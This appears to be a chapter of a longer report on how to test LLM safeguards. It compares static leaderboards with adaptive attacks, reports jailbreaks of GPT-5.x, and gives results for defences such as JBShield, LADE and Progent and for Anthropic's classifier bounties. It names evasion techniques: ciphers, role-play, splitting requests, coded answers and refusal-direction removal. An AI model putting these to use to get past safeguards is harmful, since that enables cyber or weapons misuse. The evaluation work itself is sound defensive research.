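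Failing to meet the standard is strong evidence that a model is unsafe, even if its developer uses a different threat model, because it is hard to think of one that excludes people who copy and combine public techniques. Meeting the standard is much weaker evidence of safety, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and some kinds of harm.

Developers might train their models to resist only the attacks in the standard. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could fix what it described. Developers can't block 100 million combinations one at a time, so they have a reason to address the underlying techniques. But 67 techniques are few enough to train against, and a model could become very good at resisting them without improving much against a new one. FAR.AI plans to revise the set, which should help if the new components really differ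 from the old ones.

### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, and that the most recent jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard report.

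Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name the finder, but their description fits a result that OpenAI had published on 9 July. The UK's AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each one. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some remained effective throughout long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

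The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Static, put together before the test | New jailbreaks developed over several rounds |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | None beyond what is public | Exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning, and live classifier decisions |
| Task | Chat, with at most a scripted follow-up | Included long agent tasks |
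| Date | Week of 13 July, after launch | Before launch, with fixes between rounds |
| "Universal" | At least 75% of requests in one domain | OpenAI gives no percentage |

Timm and colleagues could not run adaptive methods, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for so many attacks and requests, because each needs its own search against the live target. They also note that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models, where adaptive attacks do especially well. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore shows only that 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques failed, which is a small sample of the possible static combinations.

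AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and also had inside information, and neither test shows how much each advantage contributed to their success. A criminal can adapt but cannot read the safety monitor's reasoning, so they might need days where AISI needed hours, or might fail. To find out, an adaptive team with ordinary access would have to run the same test.

By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search had also found an attack. In the first internal tests, this attack let the model complete 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks despite the safeguards. After further fixes, the model completed none. A regression test with that attack would now show a 0% completion rate, which is correct and useful to know, but it would not have revealed what AISI was finding.

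GPT-5.5 has a similar history. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. Digital Today reports that the red-teaming took about six hours. When Timm and colleagues later ran their static attacks on GPT-5.5, they found no universal jailbreak. Because two models show this pattern, the zero for Claude Fable 5 should also be read as a result for those static attacks only, whether or not anyone has published a jailbreak for it.

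### Hidden prompts and held-out attacks

One answer to training on the test is to hide the test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, does this with its AILuminate safety benchmark: developers can practise on a public set of prompts, while the official grade comes from prompts that they don't see. If the two sets are random halves of one collection, the difference between them,

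$$\text{gap} = \text{ASR}_{\text{hidden}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{public}},$$

estimates how much a model gained from its developer's having seen the public half. The sets need to be fairly large. With 500 prompts in each and a true rate of 5% in both, chance alone will often produce a gap of one or two percentage points, and only a gap of about three points or more would be good evidence of overfitting.

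A gap of zero shows that the developer didn't merely memorise the public prompts, but not that the model can resist other techniques, because both halves contain the same ones. Suppose the museum collects 30 jailbreaks for its treasure-hunt chatbot, of which 12 are bedtime stories. If it hides ten at random, about four of those will be bedtime stories, and a filter that has learned to block bedtime stories will appear effective on both sets. The museum would learn more by hiding *all* the bedtime stories while its developer works on the filter, and then testing with them.

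Evaluators call this holding out an attack family. Pratap and colleagues' audit amounts to such a test for defences whose developers had GCG in mind. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports a related measurement, comparing single prompts with attacks that continue over several turns. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its results are mixed.

| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, several turns |
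|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

The two models look about equally safe on single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against the other model. For 8 of the 15 models that Cisco tested, the single-prompt and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 points over several turns, while attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often. Readers therefore can't estimate a model's multi-turn rate by multiplying its single-prompt rate by a fixed factor. These figures compare types of attack, not public and hidden prompts, so they don't measure how much any developer had trained on the test.

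Developers also keep private test sets. OpenAI replaced its older tests of disallowed content because models were scoring close to the maximum, and now uses difficult examples from real conversations. Its jailbreak test uses multi-turn attacks from its own red-teaming exercises. Both sets are harder than a downloaded list of prompts and are unlikely to be in a competitor's training data. But OpenAI has the prompts, so keeping them private doesn't assure outsiders that it hasn't tuned its models to them, deliberately or not.

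Secrecy also makes results hard to reproduce. Anyone who doubts a published rate on AdvBench can download the requests and run them again. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the gore test, try it on Claude or Grok, or check whether the 9-point drop reflects worse answers or a quirk of the automated grader. OpenAI's own results are also hard to compare over time. It warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores in the current table with scores from elsewhere.

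Hidden prompts don't stay hidden forever, because an evaluator testing a commercial model has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer then has a copy unless it agrees not to keep one. The evaluator can replace some of the prompts for each round of testing and keep the rest, so that scores from different years remain roughly comparable. If the retired prompts are safe to release by then, publishing them would let outsiders check the old results.

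## Building attacks for the defence under test

A developer can't train on a hidden set of attacks, but whoever compiled it did so without studying the defence under test. Real attackers can study the defence first, and in an adaptive test the red team does too.

### A mistake from image recognition

Researchers learned to test in this way on image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a classifier label a cat as a lorry. Many researchers published defences and reported that they worked against existing attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting such altered images. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that some defences had only disrupted the gradients that attack programs follow, leaving the classifiers as easy to fool as before. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues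 broke another batch of defences, whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, showing that an adaptive test can also be weak.

Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, think that research on language models has repeated the mistake. Most researchers who propose a new defence either rerun old prompts or run an automated attack such as GCG unchanged and with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what image researchers were doing ten years ago.

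### Propose, score, select, update

An adaptive attack repeats four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the next round of proposals. A teenager at the museum does this without any theory. When the chatbot's filter blocks her story about a clever fox, she guesses that the filter detected the answer in the reply, so next time she asks for the answer in French.

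Let $s_D(a)$ be the success of attack $a$ against a system with defence $D$. A static test takes some attack $a_0$ that worked well elsewhere and reports $s_D(a_0)$. An adaptive test tries to get close to

$$\max_{a \in R} s_D(a),$$

where $R$ is still the set of attacks within the adversary's reach. A low $s_D(a_0)$ may only mean that the designer of $D$ had heard of $a_0$.

Nasr and colleagues automated the loop in three ways. The first is a gradient attack, which uses the model's weights to estimate which changes of wording would make the answer the attacker wants more likely, then tries the best candidates. This works very well on images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but words can't change so gradually, so the gradient is only a rough guide and the attack needs many tries. The original version of GCG, one such attack, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in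 all, to find one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model writes the attacks. It receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again up to five times in a session. Training adjusts its weights to make successful strategies more common. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each test case and gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

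The search version changes no model weights. It keeps a pool of past attempts and asks a language model for variations on some of them, eight at a time. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's replies. Without these scores, the attacker would learn only whether each attempt succeeded. It couldn't tell which failures were more promising, so the search would become guesswork.

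Any automated attacker may also score highly without achieving anything. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but reflected a general tendency of language models and revealed little about StruQ.

### Twelve defences, one at a time

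For each of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results for all but MELON and Data Sentinel, which rely on a secret and were discussed earlier. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions.

| Type of defence | Defence | Test | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
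|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | HarmBench | 98% |
| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 100% |
| Training against known attacks | StruQ | Making the model print a set phrase | 100% of cases tested |
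| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 71% |

For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, and the originally reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

Two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material. They failed because the search produced injections that presented the harmful action as a prerequisite for the user's request, and emphasising the request gives the model no reason to resist those. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked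 with and without these defences.

Training image models on a collection of known attacks had already failed. Generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the developers generated. Filtering is also difficult, because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of real notes, and combining several filters didn't solve this.

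Percentages in different rows are generally not comparable, because the attacks differ and so does the definition of success, which is a harmful answer in one row, a forbidden action in another and a printed phrase in a third. The table therefore doesn't show that MetaSecAlign is better than Circuit Breakers. The four filters did face the same kind of search on the same benchmark, so PIGuard's 71% may reflect a real advantage, but one too small to rely on in a high-stakes setting such as a bank.

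### Two re-examinations from 2026

JBShield looks inside the model for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. The JBShield paper reports that no attack succeeded on the open model Llama-3-8B, not even an apparently adaptive version of GCG altered to weaken the first signal. However, *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the altered attack was not described in detail and the code was not released.

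Derya and Sunar therefore built their own attacks, with full knowledge of the model and the defence. An attack prompt works only if the model does not refuse it and the detector does not flag it.

| What the attack aimed at | Attacks produced for 100 requests | Success rate among those produced | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The detector's harmful-content signal | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
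| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the strongest, and it is by their measure, which excludes the requests for which the search produced no attack. Over all 100 requests, the last two attacks do equally well, so nearly all of the improvement came from aiming at the detector. A tester who had studied only how to stop a model from refusing would have found JBShield fairly secure.

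JBShield's second stage pushes the model's internal activity back towards refusing. With that stage on, the combined attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time, or on 27 of the 100 requests. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples didn't fix the weakness either.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, RTV. It takes 15 measurements across three layers of the model and flags any prompt that resembles neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. It leaves the ordinary harmful ones for the model to refuse. At a setting meant to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts they had made to beat JBShield. They attacked RTV too, again with full knowledge of the defence, and succeeded 7% of the time. Their explanation is that whatever stops the model from refusing also makes the prompt look unusual.

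This is a plausible reason for a defence to hold, but 7% is a low estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The search was limited to 600 steps and used 514.5 on average, so most attempts ran out of steps. Derya and Sunar think that those prompts were inherently hard, but a better search might have succeeded on some of them. Anyone attacking RTV would also start with an easier option, PAIR, a public method that uses a language model to rewrite requests in fluent English. RTV detected only 58% of PAIR's prompts, though the ones it missed won't all have worked on the model.

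Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) also attacked their own defence, LADE, in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. LADE looks at the probabilities that a model assigns to the first word of its answer and blocks a request if they resemble those for known harmful requests. The researchers tested LADE and four existing filters on harmful prompts, first with ordinary GCG and then with a version of GCG adapted to each defence.

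| Defence | Share detected, ordinary GCG | Share detected, adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Three defences that look almost perfect in the middle column turn out to be very different in the last one. Llama-Guard-3 and LADE have the same score against ordinary GCG, so that test gives a buyer no way of choosing between them. (The figures are detection rates. A prompt that escapes detection may still get a refusal from the model.)

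Lee and colleagues state in an appendix that LADE is not fully robust to adaptive attacks, but in the abstract they call it robust against a wide range of jailbreaks and don't mention the 48% detection rate. Their first adapted attack tried 128 candidates at each of 200 steps, a tenth of GCG's original budget. When they ran a stronger attack, the original LADE detected it only 24% of the time, and a version with examples of past evasions added to its reference list detected it 48% of the time.

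LADE probably did better than the filters for the same reason RTV did. A filter is a separate model, so an attacker can fool it without affecting the model that answers. LADE reads its signal from the answering model itself, so the attacker must change that signal and still get the harmful answer.

### Defences that act outside the model

Other defences limit what the model can do, even if injected text misleads it, instead of trying to recognise attacks. Narisetty and colleagues call these out-of-band defences and note that their developers have mostly tested them on fixed attacks, as the developers of filters used to. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and tries to optimise the injected text against the defence, forge the labels that show where text came from, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, and leak information through side effects. The developers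 of CaMeL, one of these defences, demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. The tester also records how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks the user for permission.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a first, partial version of this protocol on Progent, the rule-checking program described earlier. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a language model can update the rules during a task. They therefore disguised the harmful action as a routine step, hoping this model would permit it.

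| Area | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (office messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The workspace row doesn't measure Progent's effect, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. On Slack, the informed attack did worse than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. The Progent paper had also reported tests of adaptive attacks, using a stronger model, with success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

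Progent held against the few informed attacks described here, but it also made the agent less useful. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and an agent that does less has fewer opportunities to do harm. Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools of this type, say that nobody has yet run the important experiment, in which an optimised attack uses only actions that the rules allow.

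There is still good reason to expect more from this approach than from filters, because an attacker can get past a filter by rephrasing, but rephrasing has no effect on a line of code that forbids payments to new recipients. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) takes the idea furthest. Code decides what may happen based on where an instruction came from, regardless of what it says. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can never choose the task or trigger an action, provided that the operator labels each source correctly and nobody has tampered with the code. The proof doesn't cover what the model writes, so he could only measure how often the system resisted injections there, which was 94% of the time on unseen examples and 87% under adaptive attack.

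Because of that gap, the approach suits prompt injection, where the harm is usually an action such as a payment, better than it suits jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the harm is usually the text of the answer, and the request comes from the user, whom these systems trust. A rule about payments won't stop a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen.

### When the attacker can change the model

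Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them. The attacker can then do more than study the model. If $R_{\text{white}}$ contains the attacks open to someone who can see the weights, and $R_{\text{open}}$ those open to someone who can also change them, then

$$R_{\text{white}} \subseteq R_{\text{open}},$$

and the worst case can only get worse. Filters and bans drop out immediately, because a person who runs the model on his own computer needn't run the filter and can't be banned from his own computer.

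Refusal training stays in the weights, but it is easy to remove. Derya and Sunar report that Arditi and colleagues found, in 13 open models, that a single direction in the model's internal activity controls refusal. Removing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, even without a clever prompt, and leaves its general abilities intact. Derya and Sunar also describe Schwinn and Geisler's attack on the Circuit Breakers defence, which manipulates the numbers that represent words inside the model. The defence's developers had tested it against an attack of this kind, but Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded every time on both released models.

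The attacker can also retrain the model on examples of harmful answers. Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive this. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that such safeguards could look much more durable than they were, because small changes to the attacker's training procedure could defeat them. Safeguards against retraining therefore need adaptive testing as much as safeguards against prompting do. Testing one against a single training recipe is like testing a prompting defence against a single static prompt. Nasr and colleagues list a series of similar failures for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

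For an open model, a test that only sends prompts supports claims only about people who use the model without modifying it. To say anything about a more capable attacker, the red team has to retrain the model, vary the data and settings, and report how many examples and how much computing time it took to restore the harmful answers. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to teach it, which should take longer than uncovering material that is already there, and testers can measure the difference. A developer should also assume that attackers will develop stronger techniques, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

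### Is the unlimited attacker realistic?

The attacks in these studies mostly needed little computing power. This weakens developers' common and fair objection that no criminal has unlimited computing power and a copy of the design documents. Lee and colleagues ran all their experiments on one workstation graphics card, and the combined attack on JBShield took about 40 steps on average. RTV made the attacker's work 13 times longer, but the resulting total of roughly 515 steps is the length of a normal GCG run.

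Some adaptive attacks need very little computation. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector with a perfect score on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of a different set of injections, and all of them after one trivial change to the attack.

The objection is stronger when it concerns access. GCG needs the model's weights, so a company that keeps them private can reasonably say that an outsider can't run it on the company's model. However, AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking doesn't need the weights. One person can also do the search and share the jailbreak, so the relevant budget is that of the best-equipped person willing to share.

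A developer who wants to claim only that misuse takes a lot of effort can still do so by reporting the success rate at several levels of effort, measured in units an attacker would recognise, such as hours, queries or banned accounts.

### Signs of a weak adaptive test

Almost every author now claims to have tested adaptively, so readers have to look at what the attackers did. The easiest thing to check is whether anyone changed the attack to suit the defence. Running GCG unmodified isn't adaptive testing, however many steps it takes, as LADE's fall from 100% to 48% shows. The paper should also explain what the attack was meant to exploit. If it gives neither a description nor code, as with the original test of JBShield, readers can't tell whether the attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack has a bug.

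Fifty thousand queries may sound like a large budget, but spread over a thousand requests they allow only fifty tries each. The progress of the attack is more informative than the total number of queries. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the score stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes, then improved rapidly. Testers who had stopped early would have reported a robust defence. A convincing paper shows that the success rate levelled off well before the budget ran out.

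The attacker should also have known how the defence worked, and that knowledge should have improved the attack. It did not improve the informed attack on Slack. If the attack fails even when the defence is switched off, the testers should try again.

The last sign is that the authors never tried to break the defence themselves. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to anyone who proposes a new defence, because the designer is often in the best position to see its weaknesses. It takes an afternoon, and automated attacks are not yet good enough to replace it. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences in the same study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

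## Recruiting people who want to break the system

A list of attacks includes only what its compiler thought of, and an automated search optimises only the score its designer chose. People who want a prize can attack anything: the model, the filter, the program that grades their answers, or a fault in the software that connects them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a fault, found through a bug bounty in which Anthropic offered money to invited outsiders who could get past the filters on its model Claude. One report seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic found that the filter had flagged the harmful answers. A programming error, which a collection of published jailbreaks would not have tested for, had let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards.

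### A crowd against a search

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which over 500 people wrote prompt injections against AI agents. Together, the participants had a 100% success rate across 29 scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search mentioned earlier. Each scenario combined a task, a model and a defence.

Much of that difference comes from the number of people. Only three competitors tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. The search also had only one run per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have helped it considerably. They noticed no completely new strategy among those it tried, whereas hundreds of people start with many different ideas. A developer who hires one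 expert should expect a success rate closer to the 75% than to the 100%.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a crowd's results. In one of the competition's challenges, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so it is more likely that different people took part or tried harder. An open competition attracts beginners, experts and people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

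Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem when they sent a random sample of their red-teamers' prompts to a version of the model without safety training. Only about 16% got a harmful answer. The red-teamers had probably reworded their questions so heavily to get past the filters that they were no longer asking for the dangerous information. A low success rate per attempt can therefore result from bad attempts as easily as from good safeguards.

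### Who to recruit

A developer has roughly five kinds of people to choose from.

| Red team | Skill | Access | Motive | Cost | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Know the system well, but may share its designers' assumptions | Code, weights and logs | Salary | High, but continuous | What the company decides to release |
| Contractors | Can be chosen for a particular subject | Set by the contract | A fee and the next contract | Predictable | Usually what the client allows |
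| Government institute | High, with experience of several companies' models | Often more than a customer has | Public duty | Mostly paid by taxpayers | Summaries, sometimes without the models' names |
| Open competition | Anything from beginner to expert | Usually a text interface | Prizes, ranking, fun | Small prizes, but a lot of judging | Often detailed results |
| Bug bounty | Depends on who is invited | The guarded system, sometimes with a description of it | Prizes | Mainly payment for successes | What the programme's terms allow |

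In-house staff are the best placed to test a defence every week, but they have the most to lose from finding that it doesn't work. Entrants in an open competition owe the developer nothing and bring ideas that the staff didn't have, but most of them will be too inexperienced or too busy to find a difficult attack. Developers therefore combine the options. Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking its filters, and also had two security companies and the UK's AISI attack earlier prototypes of them.

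### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

The bounty tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one checking what users typed and the other checking the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 people. About 183 of them were active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

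Participants had to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an average answer from a model without safeguards. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on self-reported hours, so it may be too high, and their headline figure is the more cautious "over 3,000 hours".

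None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when the grader required half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. When it required the same amount of detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic could therefore say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but people did get some harmful information out of the system.

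The version of the filters that achieved this result also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which no commercial service could accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks instead of another bounty.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons within a week (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, because its finder had to supply part of an answer and change the technique for some questions. The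 other two participants had no single technique that Anthropic considered universal. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a criminal could find out only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but the successful participants needed at most a week, and a real attacker has longer. The demonstration shows that a system of this design can resist hundreds of people for five days and still have a universal jailbreak. It doesn't show that the bounty's result was wrong, since the questions were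 different.

### The successor in January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two kinds of attack found in further testing of the older design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the question. The output classifier never saw the question, so it missed the code. These attacks also make the model perform worse. On a hard science exam, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of them. The wide gap between the two scores under attack worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a version that reduces the model's performance less.

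Their main remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the question. They then reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final production version, the first screen uses the internal activity of the model that writes the answers. Red-teamers attacked all four systems. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

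| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

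The top row shows a version of the design that survived the original bounty, changed to refuse far fewer requests. Four universal jailbreaks worked against this version, so the earlier null result did not carry over to a system that Anthropic could sell.

Anthropic advertises the result in the bottom row. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, attackers found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, but after 30 hours they had found one that got it to answer at least six. Whether that attack is "universal" depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as techniques that work on a majority of the target questions, which would include this one. Six out of eight is also 75%, the threshold on FAR.AI's leaderboard, though the two tests grade answers differently.

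The lower discovery rate is weak evidence that the production system is safer than the two-stage one. If both were equally easy to break, 198,000 queries would lead to 1.74 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Treating the discoveries as independent, the chance of finding one or none is

$$e^{-1.74}(1+1.74)\approx 0.48,$$

so a result this good would come up about half the time by luck. Compared with the oldest design, where the expected number is 3.7, the chance is about 12%. The comparison has other problems too. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes before it tested the last two systems, and the systems guarded different models.

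Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but a footnote reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than any of these rates because it shows that a bounty can run to more than half a million queries and miss an attack that other people could find. The footnote covers only the two-stage system, and the production system has a different first stage.

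### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute reports its results mainly as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives several such times. In the best-known example, mentioned earlier, the time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
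| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open weights and closed weights | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The attacks behind the top row were about equally effective. The model complied with 98% of harmful requests in the ten-minute case and 89% in the seven-hour case. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than the expert's seven hours to develop a similar attack on the newer model.

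AISI measured the 40-fold increase over six months on two models it chose, and tested them on biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects, so the result doesn't show that AI systems in general became 40 times harder to break. The middle row shows how narrow the protection can be, since the same model took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on something else. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, attributes the gains to developers' investment in engineering and not to more intelligent models. If so, a developer that doesn't make that investment can't expect the same gains from its next model.

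Each duration in the table is also a single measurement. A different expert might have needed three hours or thirty. AISI's experts learn from every system they attack, so the later model may have faced a better tester than the earlier one. That would make the true improvement larger than 40-fold.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so another success adds little information. How long the jailbreak took and what the testers had to work with are more informative. In 2026, AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks, which also worked on multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking the final ones. The six-hour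 figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed. It also can't be used to extend the trend from ten minutes to seven hours, which concerns biology.

Computing power has not yet replaced these experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports a search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI processor. AISI's testers found some that worked despite this search, though they had inside information that a criminal would lack.

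### What people will do for the money

When a bounty turns up no attacks, either nobody could find one or nobody who could find one wanted to submit it. Researchers have good evidence about some effects of incentives but almost none about others.

The best-supported claim is that people do what the scoring rule rewards. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest reports in their bounty mostly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it sounded innocent, and others got the model to write answers so long that they gained points through length alone. None of the successful reports used the well-known jailbreaks that leave a request openly harmful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evaluation, not the safeguards, was the weakest part of their system. That is reassuring about the safeguards, but participants who worked on exploiting the grader had less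 time to attack the filters.

People also have little reason to go beyond what the rule requires. Anthropic paid in full for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. In its later tests, Anthropic raised the maximum prize to $35,000 and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail.

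It is less clear whether bigger prizes attract better attackers. The original bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is much less than an experienced security consultant charges. The public demonstration began without prizes. Anthropic announced $10,000 and $20,000 awards on the third day, and participants first cleared all eight questions on the sixth. The money may have attracted stronger competitors or kept them working, but everyone had also had more time by then. Separating the effect of money from that of time would require offering randomly chosen groups different prizes for the same task, which none of these tests did.

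The definition of success also affects what people look for. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the original bounty, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The bounty did pay for partial success, so his criticism applies better to the stated goal than to the payments. It applies more strongly to the later tests, in which Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for attacks that answered fewer questions. These rewards make it more informative that nobody answered all eight questions, but they also give participants less reason to report an attack that answers six, and the discovery rate in the earlier table counts those attacks.

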